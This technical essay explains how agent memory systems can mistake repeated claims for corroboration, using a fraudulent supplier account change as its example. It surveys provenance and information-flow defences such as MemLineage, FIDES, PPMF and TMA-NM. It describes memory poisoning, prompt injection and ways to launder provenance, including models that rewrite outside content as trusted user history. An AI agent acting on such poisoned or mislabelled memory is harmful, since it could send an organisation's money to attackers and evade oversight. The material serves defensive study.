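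Independence here means that the sources' errors are unrelated. Two clerks who read the same misprinted invoice will make the same mistake even if neither copies the other, so their agreement is weak evidence.

### Niger and Curveball

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies twice mistook a narrow base of evidence for a broad one. In October 2002, an official estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes included a foreign service's report that Niger planned to send Iraq several tons of uranium. According to *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter of a US presidential commission's report, this statement rested mainly on three reports that one foreign service had given the CIA. Press accounts widely identified the service as Italian, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*. One of the three reports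 contained the supposed full text of a contract for 500 tons of uranium.

Days after the estimate appeared, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a set of documents about the same deal. The International Atomic Energy Agency later found that the documents were crude forgeries, and the CIA then concluded that the original reporting was based on the same forgeries. The documents were therefore not independent confirmation of the reports, though they might have looked like it, because both had the same origin.

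Some of the other evidence was separate but supported a different claim. The CIA had sent a former ambassador to Niger, where a former prime minister told him that he knew of no uranium contract but recalled that an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss trade in 1999, which he had taken to mean uranium. The US Senate Intelligence Committee's *Niger Conclusions* (2004) found that most analysts thought the ambassador's report made the original reports more credible, while State Department analysts thought it supported their view that Niger was unlikely to sell. At most, the meeting was evidence that Iraq was interested in uranium, not that a contract had been signed.

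Britain also said publicly that Iraq had sought uranium "from Africa". The statement named no source, so readers couldn't tell whether it was independent of the three reports. The forgeries alone don't show that the British claim was false.

Strictly speaking, circular reporting occurs when someone passes on a claim and then mistakes it for confirmation when it comes back to them. The Niger reports show a related fault, in which a claim from one origin reaches an analyst several times.

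An Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball made up claims about mobile factories for biological weapons. The Pentagon's human intelligence service distributed almost 100 of his reports about them between January 2000 and September 2001. The 2002 estimate attributed its judgement to multiple sources because three other people had each provided one report that seemed to agree with his. One of them later recanted. The Pentagon's service had declared another a fabricator five months before the estimate, and the third also proved problematic.

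The commission treats these as four separate people, so the main failure was relying on one bad source, with thin and faulty support. If analysts had counted people instead of reports, they would have reduced about 103 reports to four sources, or three without the known fabricator. They would have seen how little evidence they had, but the three sources would still have agreed on something false.

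Analysts were also reassured by accurate details, such as the existence of buildings Curveball had described. A CIA officer who distrusted him objected that this showed only that he had been there. A liar who knew the site would get the same details right, so they barely raise the odds that he was telling the truth. Similarly, a correct invoice number does little to authenticate the supplier's email, because a fraudster who has read the supplier's mailbox also knows it.

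The commission found a similar problem in the President's daily briefing, where frequent reports on one topic seemed to confirm one another even if they all came from one source. An agent that retrieves five notes with the same origin presents its model with much the same appearance of confirmation.

### How shared mistakes reveal copying

Intelligence analysts usually know which agency sent a report, but websites often copy one another without attribution, so software that combines their data has to infer who copied. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, proposed detecting copying by looking for shared mistakes. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so good independent sources often agree on the right answer but rarely make the same mistake.

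Their formulas show how large the difference is. Suppose, as they did in a test on real data, that each source is wrong 20% of the time, there are 100 equally likely wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its entries.

| What two sources give for one item | Chance if independent | Chance if one copies the other | The odds of copying are multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true value | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
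| The same false value | 0.0004 | 0.160 | 400 |
| Different values | 0.360 | 0.072 | 0.2 |

If the initial chance of copying is 20% and two sources agree on ten true values, the chance that one copied the other rises to about 61%. If one of those ten shared values is false, the chance is 99.8%. Common errors are weaker evidence of copying, because many people may make them independently. The shared error in this example multiplies the odds of copying by about 400, but it would multiply them by only about 8 if there were just two possible wrong answers.

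To use this method, a program must already know which values are false, which is what it is trying to find out. Dong and colleagues therefore alternate between estimating which sources copy and which values are true. In their example, five websites list the employers of five researchers. Site 1 is always right, while sites 4 and 5 copy site 3 with some changes. A majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong.

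Their program first estimates an 87% probability of copying between sites 1 and 2, and 99% for the links among sites 3, 4 and 5. It gives likely copies less weight and gets four employers right. When it recalculates with those answers, the probability for sites 1 and 2 falls to 18%, because all their shared values are true, while the other links stay above 95%. It gets the fifth employer right only after it also gives more weight to accurate sites.

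The program still counts suspected copiers, since they also add information of their own. It weights each source's vote by the chance that the source provided the value independently. For instance, if three sources agree, each pair has a 40% chance of being linked and a copier copies 80% of its values, the sources count as 2.08 votes. This gives suspected copiers too much weight. A source with a 50% chance of having copied its value gets half a vote, which in the version that weighs accuracy would double the odds in the supplier example, while the direct calculation multiplied them by 1.5.

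For the test on real data, they used 24,364 listings from 877 online bookshops and checked the authors against the covers of 100 books.

| Method | Correct author lists out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71 |
| Weighing each shop's accuracy | 79 |
| Detecting copying | 83 |
| Both | 87 |
| Both, with similar lists counted as partial agreement | 89 |

A majority vote among only the ten shops that others seemed to copy most was right for 58% of the lists, so being copied was not a sign of quality.

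### How a wrong majority strengthens itself

A program that scores sources and claims together can raise a wrong majority's scores each time it repeats the calculation. It accepts the majority's values, then rates the sources that supplied them as accurate, which gives their other values more weight too. Sources in the correct minority lose influence because they disagreed with sources rated accurate. In the five-website example, a program that ignored copying would rank sites 3 and 4 as the most accurate. In simulations where 80% of the sources were copiers, Dong and colleagues found that methods that weighed accuracy but ignored copying did worse than a plain majority vote.

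Copy detection reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. In another simulation, ten independent sources were wrong 90% of the time and rarely agreed. Nine copiers of one source then gained a slight lead, the program rated them as more accurate, and their answers gradually came to dominate the results.

A coordinated attacker can also keep its sources from looking like copiers. Dong and colleagues simulated 25 ordinary sources, five of them independent, and added others that all gave the same false value. Even 1,000 added sources couldn't change one accepted value if they copied everything else from a single leader. But six were enough if they copied only half of the leader's other values and chose the rest at random, and four were enough if they copied 80% and the leader was right about everything else. Changing five values this way took more than 700 sources, but the supplier fraud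 requires only one false account number.

The method also needs sources that cover many of the same items. Only 2,916 of roughly 385,000 pairs of bookshops had at least ten books in common, and a fraudster's new email address has no history to compare. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes a method that uses the dates when sources change their values. The survey adds that copying may also be indirect or start from a shared third source.

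### One source, several memories

An agent's software often makes the copies itself, so it can record the copying instead of inferring it. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the software ignores copying in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*. They planted an old answer to each of 190 questions in four memory systems. In one version, the system stored the answer once. In another, it also retrieved the answer six times without saving anything. In the third, it saved a derived note after each retrieval. In all three, the system then received a correction containing the right answer.

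Reading alone did no harm. The agent answered 98.4% of the questions correctly in the first two versions, but only 64% to 68% when the system had saved the extra notes. Those notes still dominated retrieval 30 queries later, although the system had saved nothing more. The accounts agent's own payment records could crowd out a genuine correction in the same way. A-MemGuard is also vulnerable to this, because it compares retrieved notes without checking whether they share an origin.

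As a remedy, Li and colleagues give each original claim a family label, which every note derived from that claim inherits. The system shows the model at most one note per family. When a verified correction arrives, the system stops showing notes from the family that the correction replaces, tells the model to prefer verified facts, and checks the final answer against them. Across two sets of saved notes for each question, these measures raised accuracy from 82.5% to 92.0% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 78.2% to 91.6% with Kimi K2.6.

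This gain depended on the verified evidence. With only the family limit and the exclusion of replaced notes, DeepSeek's accuracy was 63.7%, well below the figure without any defence. Adding the verified evidence raised it to 91.2%. In a separate test where the correction was missing or unreliable, the full method reduced accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2%. The benchmark supplied the correct family labels, which a memory system in real use would have to create and preserve.

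### Recognising an echo between agents

Full circular reporting can occur when agents share memories. Suppose the accounts agent tells a purchasing agent the supplier's new account number, and the purchasing agent later repeats it in a message. The accounts agent could mistake its own claim for confirmation.

Xu (2026), in *Mesh Memory Protocol*, describes a way for agents to detect this. Each shared item has a key computed from its contents, together with the keys of its ancestors, which are all the items it derives from, directly or indirectly. The receiving agent also keeps a list of the keys it has produced itself. An incoming item is an echo if

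ancestors of the incoming item ∩ keys the receiver has produced ≠ ∅,

which means that at least one key is in both sets. Rewording the claim doesn't defeat this check, because it compares keys instead of text.

The check detects only repeats of the accounts agent's own claims. If two other agents repeat a third agent's note, neither message contains the accounts agent's keys, so the check treats both as fresh. The accounts agent could find the overlap by also comparing the two messages' recorded ancestors.

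The check can also reject real confirmation. Suppose the purchasing agent reads the accounts agent's note, asks a staff member to phone the supplier, and reports that the number is correct. The check would treat that report as an echo because it descends from the original note, even though the phone call added new evidence. To avoid this, the software would have to record the call as a separate origin and test whether an item has any origin the receiver hasn't already counted.

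Information from outside the network is harder to trace. In Xu's companion paper, *Symbolic-Vector Attention Fusion for Collective Intelligence* (2026), an original observation has no ancestors, so two agents that read the same web page produce two items that appear unrelated. Saving the page's address and a hash of its contents as the first ancestor would reveal the shared source, but it wouldn't reveal that two websites had rewritten the same press release.

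The companion paper also treats an item that other agents build on as high quality, and protects it from deletion while items derived from it remain. The example of the most-copied bookshops shows why this is risky. A false account number would look more valuable each time another agent reused it.

Xu reports on working deployments and doesn't measure how many echoes the check catches or misses. The paper prints one captured item in full, and a software bug had made that item its own parent. The bug, which Xu has since fixed, shows that the check can fail without an attacker. All three agents in the main deployment ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and agents that share a model may misread a document in the same way even when their items have separate ancestors.

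### What separate origins may still share

Counting distinct origins is safer than counting notes, because an agent can turn one email into any number of notes. But it is only a modest obstacle to an attacker who can open a second email account or put up another web page. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls planting several agreeing items "manufactured corroboration" and gives agreement among untrusted items no weight.

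Bayes' rule also limits what agreement can achieve when origins might share something upstream. Let h be the chance that, if a claim is false, a single cause makes every source support it. That cause could be a fraudster who controls them all or a database they all copied. The sources then have at least a chance h of agreeing on the false claim, and at most a chance of 1 of agreeing on a true one. So their agreement can multiply the odds by no more than

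1 ÷ h.

If h is 5%, the limit is 20. In the supplier example, the odds start at 1 to 4, so they can't rise above 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%, even if a hundred sources agree. For the probability to reach the 94% in the first table, h would have to be at most 1 in 64.

An agent should choose a second source that is unlikely to be corrupted by the same person or fault as the first. Someone who has taken over a supplier's mailbox may be able to reset the password for its online billing portal, so the two may not be independent. Calling the number already on file is safer, because control of the mailbox doesn't give the fraudster control of that phone.

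## Can a memory's lineage limit what the agent does with it?

Even before anyone phones the supplier, the accounts agent can use its note to tell the bookkeeper that an email has announced a new account number, but it shouldn't send money to that account. The agent can follow this rule without estimating how likely the number is to be right, as long as it has a record of where the note came from and a list of the actions that such a note can't authorise.

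Microsoft's rule of thumb for designers is that anything an agent can do for its user could also result from a model's mistake or an attacker's injection. This is another reason to enforce the limits in software outside the model. The methods for this come from information-flow control, a branch of computer security that dates from the 1970s.

### Integrity levels, taint and endorsement

In 1977, K. J. Biba of MITRE published rules for protecting data against corruption. Each program and piece of data has an integrity level, meaning how far it is trusted. Under the basic rule, as Girrens and Wang (2026) summarise it in *SPA*, low-integrity data should not influence actions that require higher-integrity inputs. If paying an invoice requires trusted inputs, an unverified email can't supply the account number, even if the number is correct.

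Biba's versions of the rule differ in how far they trust programs, as teaching slides from Purdue University explain. The ring policy lets a program read anything, on the assumption that it processes its inputs correctly. Prompt injection makes that a poor assumption for a language model. Under the low-water-mark policy, a program that reads less trusted data drops to the level of that data:

new level = min(level of the program, level of the data).

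Anything the program then modifies can be no more trusted than the program itself. So after an agent reads a stranger's email, any notes it writes would be untrusted.

Dorothy Denning had described a more general structure, the lattice, in 1976. The labels in a lattice have an order, and any two of them have a join, which is the least restrictive label that covers both. With only two integrity labels, the join of trusted and untrusted is untrusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes labels that list everyone who could have written an item. If A, B and C could have written one text and B, C and D another, the label on a summary of both is {A, B, C, D}. For secrecy, by contrast, a summary of two confidential texts is safe only for people allowed to read both.

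Passing labels from inputs to outputs is called taint tracking. Rewording the content doesn't change its label, so a harmless-looking paraphrase of a hostile email is as untrusted as the email.

If labels could only become more restrictive, a genuine change of bank details that arrived by email could never lead to a payment. Endorsement is a controlled step that raises an item's integrity, such as the bookkeeper's phone call. The equivalent step for secrets is declassification. *MemLineage* and similar systems need some form of endorsement, and Louck takes two conditions for it from earlier research. Only a party trusted on the matter may raise an item's integrity, and an attacker who controls only untrusted data must not be able to trigger the change. An email containing the words "verified by phone" therefore doesn't count as an endorsement.

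### How taint spreads

Dependency explosion affects labels as well as provenance records, so one untrusted email can taint the rest of the session. Researchers call this spread of restrictions label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every item carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

Costa and colleagues measured how restricting an agent's actions affects task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in four simulated settings, with attacks hidden in what the tools return. They ran a basic agent on GPT-4o, then added taint tracking and a policy that blocked consequential actions in untrusted contexts. With no attack under way, the policy reduced the share of tasks completed from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking, from 93.3% to 20.0% in Slack, and from 75.0% to 37.0% in Workspace. The share of travel tasks completed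 didn't fall, because many of them use tools that the policy allowed in untrusted contexts.

Dividing the work among several agents keeps some of the taint from spreading. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated tasks of up to 20 linked tool calls without a language model. Each simulated agent kept the most restrictive label it had encountered, as an agent with persistent memory might. The labels marked sensitive data rather than untrusted data, but both kinds combine in the same way.

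Agents that could message each other directly did best, because a message that passes through an intermediary taints the intermediary. With five working agents and four sensitive tool calls, the share of calls under the restrictive label was about five percentage points higher when messages went through a central hub than in the ideal layout. Using more agents helped, but it also created more connections to monitor. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents helped too. No layout stopped the taint from spreading, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that agent systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

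### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, reduce label creep by hiding untrusted text from the model that decides what to do.

CaMeL, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, uses two models. As Girrens and Wang explain, a privileged model turns the user's request into a program without access to what the tools return. A quarantined model reads emails and web pages but can't change the program. Each value carries metadata, called capabilities, that records where it came from and who may receive it. Before a tool runs, CaMeL checks these capabilities against the tool's policy, which might require the account number in a payment to come from a trusted source.

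The protection depends on developers writing each policy correctly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, which makes it hard to prove in advance how information will flow through them.

FIDES, from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. If a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the current context, the software stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents, and the answer goes into another variable.

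FIDES can endorse an answer because it is short. A policy may let a yes-or-no answer drawn from an untrusted email influence a consequential action, since an attacker can't fit an instruction into one bit. But the attacker may still control whether the answer is yes or no. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts FIDES to agents that operate a computer, also warns that a planner could eventually learn everything in a variable by querying it repeatedly, even if each answer is short. The adapted version therefore lets the planner reuse each variable at most five times.

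On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent with GPT-4o. Hiding untrusted data reduced that to 21, and adding policy checks reduced it to zero. These counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues inspected and decided the benchmark had scored wrongly. With the checks on and no attack, FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four settings. The basic agent completed 42% under the same policies and 84% without them, so FIDES recovered only a small part of the loss the policies caused. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, its lead over the basic agent under the same policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

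The policies in this test would not necessarily have stopped the supplier fraud, because they didn't check the arguments of tool calls. The planner could put the account number into a payment without reading the email, and the money would go to the fraudster. FIDES can enforce a stricter policy that also requires a trusted recipient. Microsoft (2026) now offers FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its software for building agents.

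### When the session ends

During a run, FIDES would correctly label a note based on the supplier email, because a model's output inherits the labels of everything in its context. But according to MemLineage, FIDES erases its labels when the run ends, so a saved note has no label when the agent retrieves it in April.

This gap is in what the system stores. The formal model that Costa and colleagues use already labels anything a tool writes to storage, so a developer could save that label with the note.

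SPA, a system Girrens and Wang published in August 2026, keeps such labels. In their example, an agent retrieves an invoice on Monday that contains an attacker's account number, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay that invoice. SPA's planning model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. The model receives descriptions of stored results, such as their format and purpose, but not the results themselves. The software then checks the whole plan against the labels. Retrieving Monday's invoice restores its untrusted label, so SPA would reject a payment that required trusted inputs.

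To test this, Girrens and Wang split each AgentDojo task into a series of requests and ran them on GPT-5.4 nano. When there was no attack, enforcing the labels reduced the share of tasks completed from 62.5% to 35.3%. It reduced the attack success rate only from 0.3% to 0.2%, because planning before reading had already stopped almost every attack. The labels might help more against delayed memory poisoning, which Girrens and Wang acknowledge their test barely covers.

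Other successors try to keep the agent working when a label blocks it. *APPA* (2026) describes Prudentia, an extension of FIDES that shows the model the labels and policies and lets the model choose between endorsing the data and requesting human approval. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes two systems that extend the tracking to groups of agents. Multi-CaMeL sends trusted instructions and tool data between agents through separate channels, and SafeFlow passes risk labels along a graph of tasks, messages and tool events.

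### How MemLineage labels a rewritten note

MemLineage, from May 2026, deals directly with notes that a model writes in its own words. The record for each note contains:

- the text, its writer and the time of writing
- hashes of the source data and of the model's context at that time
- a trust level
- the note's parents, which are the stored items that were in the context, with a weight for each.

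The writer signs the record, and the system adds it to a Merkle log. Deleting an item leaves a marker in the log, so nobody can quietly remove it from the history.

Trust levels run from 0 to 3, with higher numbers meaning less trust: 0 for trusted, 1 for derived from trusted items, 2 for derived from untrusted items and 3 for external. Each parent's weight, from 0 to 1, estimates how much it influenced the new note. The simplest method gives every item in the context a weight of 1. Another has a second language model judge the influence. A third uses attention values, which requires access to the model's internals. MemLineage leaves testing this third method to later work.

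The new note's level is

level = the highest level among parents whose weight is above τ,

where τ is a threshold that the developer sets. Suppose the agent writes a note from the supplier email, at level 3 with a weight of 0.9, and an instruction from the bookkeeper, at level 0 with a weight of 0.6. If τ is 0.30, both parents count and the note gets a 3. If the email's weight were only 0.2, the note would get a 0. An external label therefore reaches the end of any chain in which every link has a weight above τ.

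When the agent retrieves a note, the software checks the note's signature and log entry and attaches its label. Before a sensitive tool runs, a gate checks the labels on the notes that the call's arguments came from. The gate can have a separate rule for each argument. For example, it might let a trusted bill or a new request from the user set the recipient of a payment, but not let an external note do so.

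These separate rules limit label creep, since an untrusted email elsewhere in the context doesn't have to block a payment whose details come from a trusted bill. MemLineage compares rules for each argument with a gate that judges the context as a whole, using 13 scripted cases that mix trusted and untrusted material. The gate allowed none of the legitimate actions. The rules for each argument allowed nine of them and blocked the attacker's value in all 13 cases.

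If an argument breaks a rule, the gate can refuse the call, ask the user, or remove the untrusted text and let the agent try again. It can also replace the argument with a value from a trusted source. In the supplier case, that replacement would send the payment to the old account even if the change were genuine, so asking the bookkeeper would be safer.

### What MemLineage's tests measured

The main test uses three attacks in which the attacker's text and the agent's behaviour are both scripted. The first two imitate AgentPoison and MemoryGraft. In the third, the agent rewrites hostile text as its own note and later acts on it.

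| Defence | Record from an unregistered writer | Poisoned record saved under the agent's signature | Hostile text rewritten by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Signatures and log only | blocked | succeeds | succeeds |
| Full system | blocked | blocked | blocked |

Signatures stop the planted record when its writer has no registered key. They don't help when the agent signs the harmful note itself.

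Each result in the table is one fixed outcome, not a rate over many attempts. The full system used the simplest weights, assigning 1 to everything in the context. The table therefore supports saving taint with each memory and checking it before sensitive actions, but provides no evidence that estimated weights work.

In a smaller test with real models, an agent summarised an external document in one session and retrieved the summary in the next. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex made the forbidden tool call in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10. Neither did so with MemLineage, but with so few trials, the 95% intervals for those rates extend to 16% and 28%. GPT-5.2 never made the call, even without a defence.

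The researchers also tested the gate in AgentDojo with GPT-5.3-Codex, using six test cases, each pairing a banking task with an attack. Under ordinary settings, one of the six attacks succeeded without a defence and none with the gate. They then made the agent deliberately vulnerable by having it treat records in tool outputs as trusted instructions, and made the planted text look like a payment command. All six attacks then succeeded both without a defence and with signatures alone, but none succeeded with the gate.

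Blocking the attack didn't always let the agent complete the user's task. In the vulnerable setup, the agent completed two of the six tasks when the gate only refused bad calls, and four when the gate removed untrusted text or replaced bad values. For the replacements, the researchers supplied trusted bill details from the benchmark's answers. A real firm would have to get those details from an authenticated source. AgentDojo also has no memory between sessions, so the experiment tested the gate but not the tracking of lineage over time.

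### How a chain of rewriting can lose the label

MemLineage examines longer chains with a scripted judge that becomes less confident at each step. The weight of link K is

0.9 × 0.7^(K−1).

The table shows these weights and whether the external label survives at three thresholds.

| Number of rewritings, K | Weight of the last link | τ = 0.10 | τ = 0.30 | τ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | kept | kept | kept |
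| 2 | 0.630 | kept | kept | kept |
| 3 | 0.441 | kept | kept | lost |
| 4 | 0.309 | kept | kept | lost |
| 5 | 0.216 | kept | lost | lost |

The system compares each weight with τ separately rather than multiplying them, so a single link with a weight below τ is enough to lose the label. Raising τ makes the label easier to lose, even though a higher threshold may look stricter.

The paper recommends a threshold of at most 0.30 for chains of three rewritings and about 0.10 for chains of five. Under this formula, both values would keep the label, but so would any threshold below 0.441 for three rewritings and any below 0.216 for five. The recommended values are the highest ones tested that worked. At 0.10, the label would last through seven rewritings and disappear at the eighth, when the weight falls to 0.074.

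If no parent has a weight above τ, the note loses its label and MemLineage gives it level 0, the same as an instruction from the bookkeeper. Suppose τ is 0.30 and the agent first writes the supplier note in March, then rewrites it every month. The gate would let the fifth version, written in July, authorise a payment to the fraudster.

The steady decline is an assumption, though. Each weight measures how much a version was influenced by the one just before it, and there is no obvious reason why the fifth version should depend less on the fourth than the first did on the email. If every version copies the account number, a good judge might score each link at about 0.9, and the label would last indefinitely, while a poor judge might miss the link at the first step. A script supplied the scores, so the test can't show how a real judge would behave.

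An attacker could also try to weaken a link. In one scripted case, the hostile parent had a weight of 0.20 and the trusted parents had high weights. With τ at 0.30, the note passed as trusted and the harmful action went ahead. The same happened when the agent saved a note without recording its parent. An attacker could target the judge too, since it reads the hostile text and might follow an instruction to give that text a low score. MemLineage passes the text to the judge as quoted data, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Louck argues that attackers can launder lineage itself.

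Stricter settings blocked the scripted cases but had drawbacks. Refusing sensitive actions based on notes without parents also blocked a genuine instruction that the user had saved directly. Setting τ to zero counts every parent with any estimated influence, so label creep returns if the judge gives small weights to irrelevant emails.

Even perfect weights would pass on a wrong starting label. If a tool marked as trusted repeats the fraudster's email, that text enters memory at level 0, and every note derived from it could be allowed to authorise a payment.

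## Does tying authority to origin close the gaps?

MemLineage loses an email's external label if it underestimates how much the email influenced a note. Two schemes from the summer of 2026 try to prevent this by setting a memory's authority from its origin when the memory enters the store. Later rewriting can't raise that authority. Only an event outside the text can, such as the bookkeeper's approval.

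### The least trusted source sets the limit

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, describe the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall, or PPMF. It stores each memory as a record with six parts:

m = (c, s, τ, h, r, e),

where c is the content, s the source, τ the trust level, h the history of changes, r the risk labels, and e a flag showing whether the memory derives from outside content. The language model writes only c. The surrounding software fills in the rest from its own logs, so a note gains nothing by containing the words "confirmed by the user".

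The trust levels, from lowest to highest, are:

unknown < external < trusted tool < user history < user confirmed < system.

If a note draws on several sources, each claim in it follows the rule

authority of the claim ≤ lowest authority among the sources that support it.

If one note contains the bookkeeper's rule for naming files and the account number from the supplier's email, the rule can keep the level "user history" while the account number stays "external". This avoids giving the whole note one label, but the software has to identify which source supports each claim. PPMF first looks for an explicit pointer from the tool call to a memory. Without one, it matches identifiers such as account numbers and web addresses. If nothing clearly matches, it applies the lowest level among all the retrieved memories, so an unrelated email could hold up a legitimate payment.

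Before a tool runs, PPMF compares the claim's authority with the risk of the action:

| Action | Lowest authority that can justify it |
|---|---|
| Searching or reading | external |
| Opening a saved workflow or account page | user history |
| Sending, posting or deleting | user confirmed |
| Paying or booking | user confirmed |
| Changing a password or other secret | user confirmed |

The accounts agent could therefore use the supplier note to answer a question, but it couldn't pay the new account until the software had recorded that the bookkeeper had confirmed the account for payments.

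### What PPMF's tests measured

Xu and colleagues had six small open-weight models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) write memories from hostile material. In scenarios based on AgentDojo, 95.8% to 100% of the resulting memories made outside content look like the user's history, an established workflow or a confirmation. Without a defence, the agent then carried out the attacker's action in only 5.2% to 49.0% of cases. The attack success rate can therefore be low even when almost every note in memory has lost its source.

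These laundering rates are far above the 17.8% that Zhan and colleagues measured on newer models, which usually left out the weakly sourced claims. The models in the PPMF test were also told to write helpful memories and were not asked to track sources. The higher rates are better read as what careless consolidation can do than as typical.

PPMF blocked every attack in the main tests and allowed every confirmed action. In 726 cases built from recorded AgentDojo runs, it stopped all 629 attacks, while a content filter let 51.8% of them through. When the researchers added 20 distracting memories and the agent retrieved ten memories, PPMF still stopped every attack but allowed only 79.4% of legitimate actions, because retrieval sometimes missed the confirmed memory. Retrieving 20 memories raised the share of legitimate actions allowed to 99.0%.

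PPMF's perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because every legitimate high-risk action in the tests came with a recorded confirmation and no attack did. PPMF reads that record, so it should get every case right if the software works.

The scheme needs both a reliable record of authority and a check before the action. In two synthetic tests of a partial version, in which the model wrote the source into the note but there was no check before the action, attacks succeeded 96.7% and 100% of the time. Another partial version, which checked authority without a reliable record of it, stopped the attacks but also blocked every legitimate action.

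Xu and colleagues also damaged the records on purpose:

| Fault in the records | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Source missing from 10% | 0% | 88.7% |
| Source missing from 20% | 0% | 81.4% |
| Confirmation missing from 20% | 0% | 78.4% |
| 10% of sources wrongly changed to "user history" | 0% | 100% |
| 10% of confirmations forged | 8.8% | 100% |
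| 10% of risky actions labelled read-only | 11.2% | 100% |

When information is missing, PPMF treats it as "unknown" and refuses, so some of the firm's work doesn't get done. False information lets attacks through roughly in proportion to the share of false records. The wrong "user history" labels did no harm only because the actions required a confirmation.

### Authority that an attacker can't raise

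Louck proposed a similar scheme in June 2026, with stricter rules for raising authority. It is called TMA-NM, for "Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable". A defence D assigns each memory x an authority D(x). Louck calls the defence malleable if an attacker has some transformation t for which

D(t(x)) > D(x),

without any trusted party having agreed to the increase. The transformations are the three laundering routes: the agent's own summary, a trusted tool that repeats hostile content, and several planted items that appear to corroborate one another.

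The idea, including Louck's two conditions for endorsement, comes from non-malleable information-flow control, which Cecchetti, Myers and Arden formalised in 2017. They call the limit on who may raise an item's integrity "transparent endorsement" and the rule against an attacker triggering that change "robust declassification".

TMA-NM labels each item by the authenticated channel it came through. Items from the user or a trusted tool can justify consequential actions, the agent's own notes can inform answers, and outside content cannot authorize actions. An item derived from others gets the least trusted label among them. A tool's output counts as trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and everything the agent passed to it was trusted.

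An agent can use an untrusted value in a consequential action only if at least two independent trusted parties support that exact value or the user approves the action. Parties count as independent if they have separate cryptographic identities, separate administrators and no shared upstream source of data. The user's approval is a token for one tool, value and amount, with a timestamp and a random number that prevents reuse. If the account number changes after the bookkeeper approves, the token no longer works.

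The system records its writes and decisions in a hash chain. That log helps an auditor find a channel that has been mislabelling content, but it doesn't stop attacks.

### The supplier's new account under these rules

In March, the supplier email arrives as untrusted external content, and the agent's note inherits that label whatever its wording. In April, the agent proposes paying the new account. TMA-NM then goes through these steps:

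1. It reads the account number from the proposed payment.
2. It looks for untrusted memories that put this number forward. If there were none, it would allow the payment, but here it finds the note.
3. It counts the independent trusted parties that support the number. The firm's supplier register still has the old number, so the count is zero.
4. It looks for an unused approval of this payment. Finding none, it refuses to pay and asks the bookkeeper.

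If the bookkeeper phones the supplier and learns that the change is genuine, an approval lets this one payment go ahead. Next month's payment needs another approval unless two trusted parties now support the new number. Louck's example is an internal registry and a confirmation from a bank.

This rule is sometimes stricter than the evidence requires. A supplier reached on its known phone number is a good enough source for its own bank details, and a second party may know less. Two sources can also offer less protection than they appear to. If the bookkeeper updates the register by copying the fraudster's email, the register still counts as one of the two confirmations, and only the bank's check can stop the payment.

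### What the theorems establish

Louck describes the pipeline of writing, retrieving and acting in TLA+, a language for specifying how a system can change state. A program called TLC then searches every state the system can reach. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement for two trusted parties.

In plain words, the three theorems are:

- A defence fails if it decides authority from a note's content, or from a lineage link that depends on the content. TLC finds a path to failure in which an attacker's text enters memory, the agent paraphrases it, and the agent acts on it.
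- Without a record of origin made at writing time, the system can reach an unsafe state.
- If authority follows origin and rises only through two trusted parties or a fresh approval, none of the 3,270 reachable states is unsafe.

Searching such a small model doesn't cover a store with thousands of notes, so Louck adds an inductive argument, which shows that every possible step from a safe state leads to another safe state. TLC checked the steps within the model, and Louck argues by hand that the number of notes and sessions makes no difference.

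The third theorem is nearly true by construction, because in the model paraphrasing changes a note's text and links but never its origin label, and the condition for allowing an action is the safety property itself. The proof shows that the rules don't contradict one another or leave a gap between steps, but it can't show that a real agent's software will attach the right label or recognise which note an account number came from.

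### Tests on eight models

Louck compared five approaches on eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He tested each model against direct attacks and the three laundering routes, with 24 trials of each.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed, with two trusted supporters | Legitimate actions allowed without asking, with no such support |
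|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust scoring by content | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Capabilities within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The attack success rates for the other defences depend more on the models than on the defences. Each defence is a fixed rule that either permits a given type of attack or forbids it. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 74% of trials through summaries, 68% through tools and 61% through false corroboration, for an average of 68%, the same as with trust scoring. The lineage rule stopped only false corroboration, which gives (74 + 68 + 0) ÷ 3 = 47%. More cautious models would have lowered both averages without any change to the defences.

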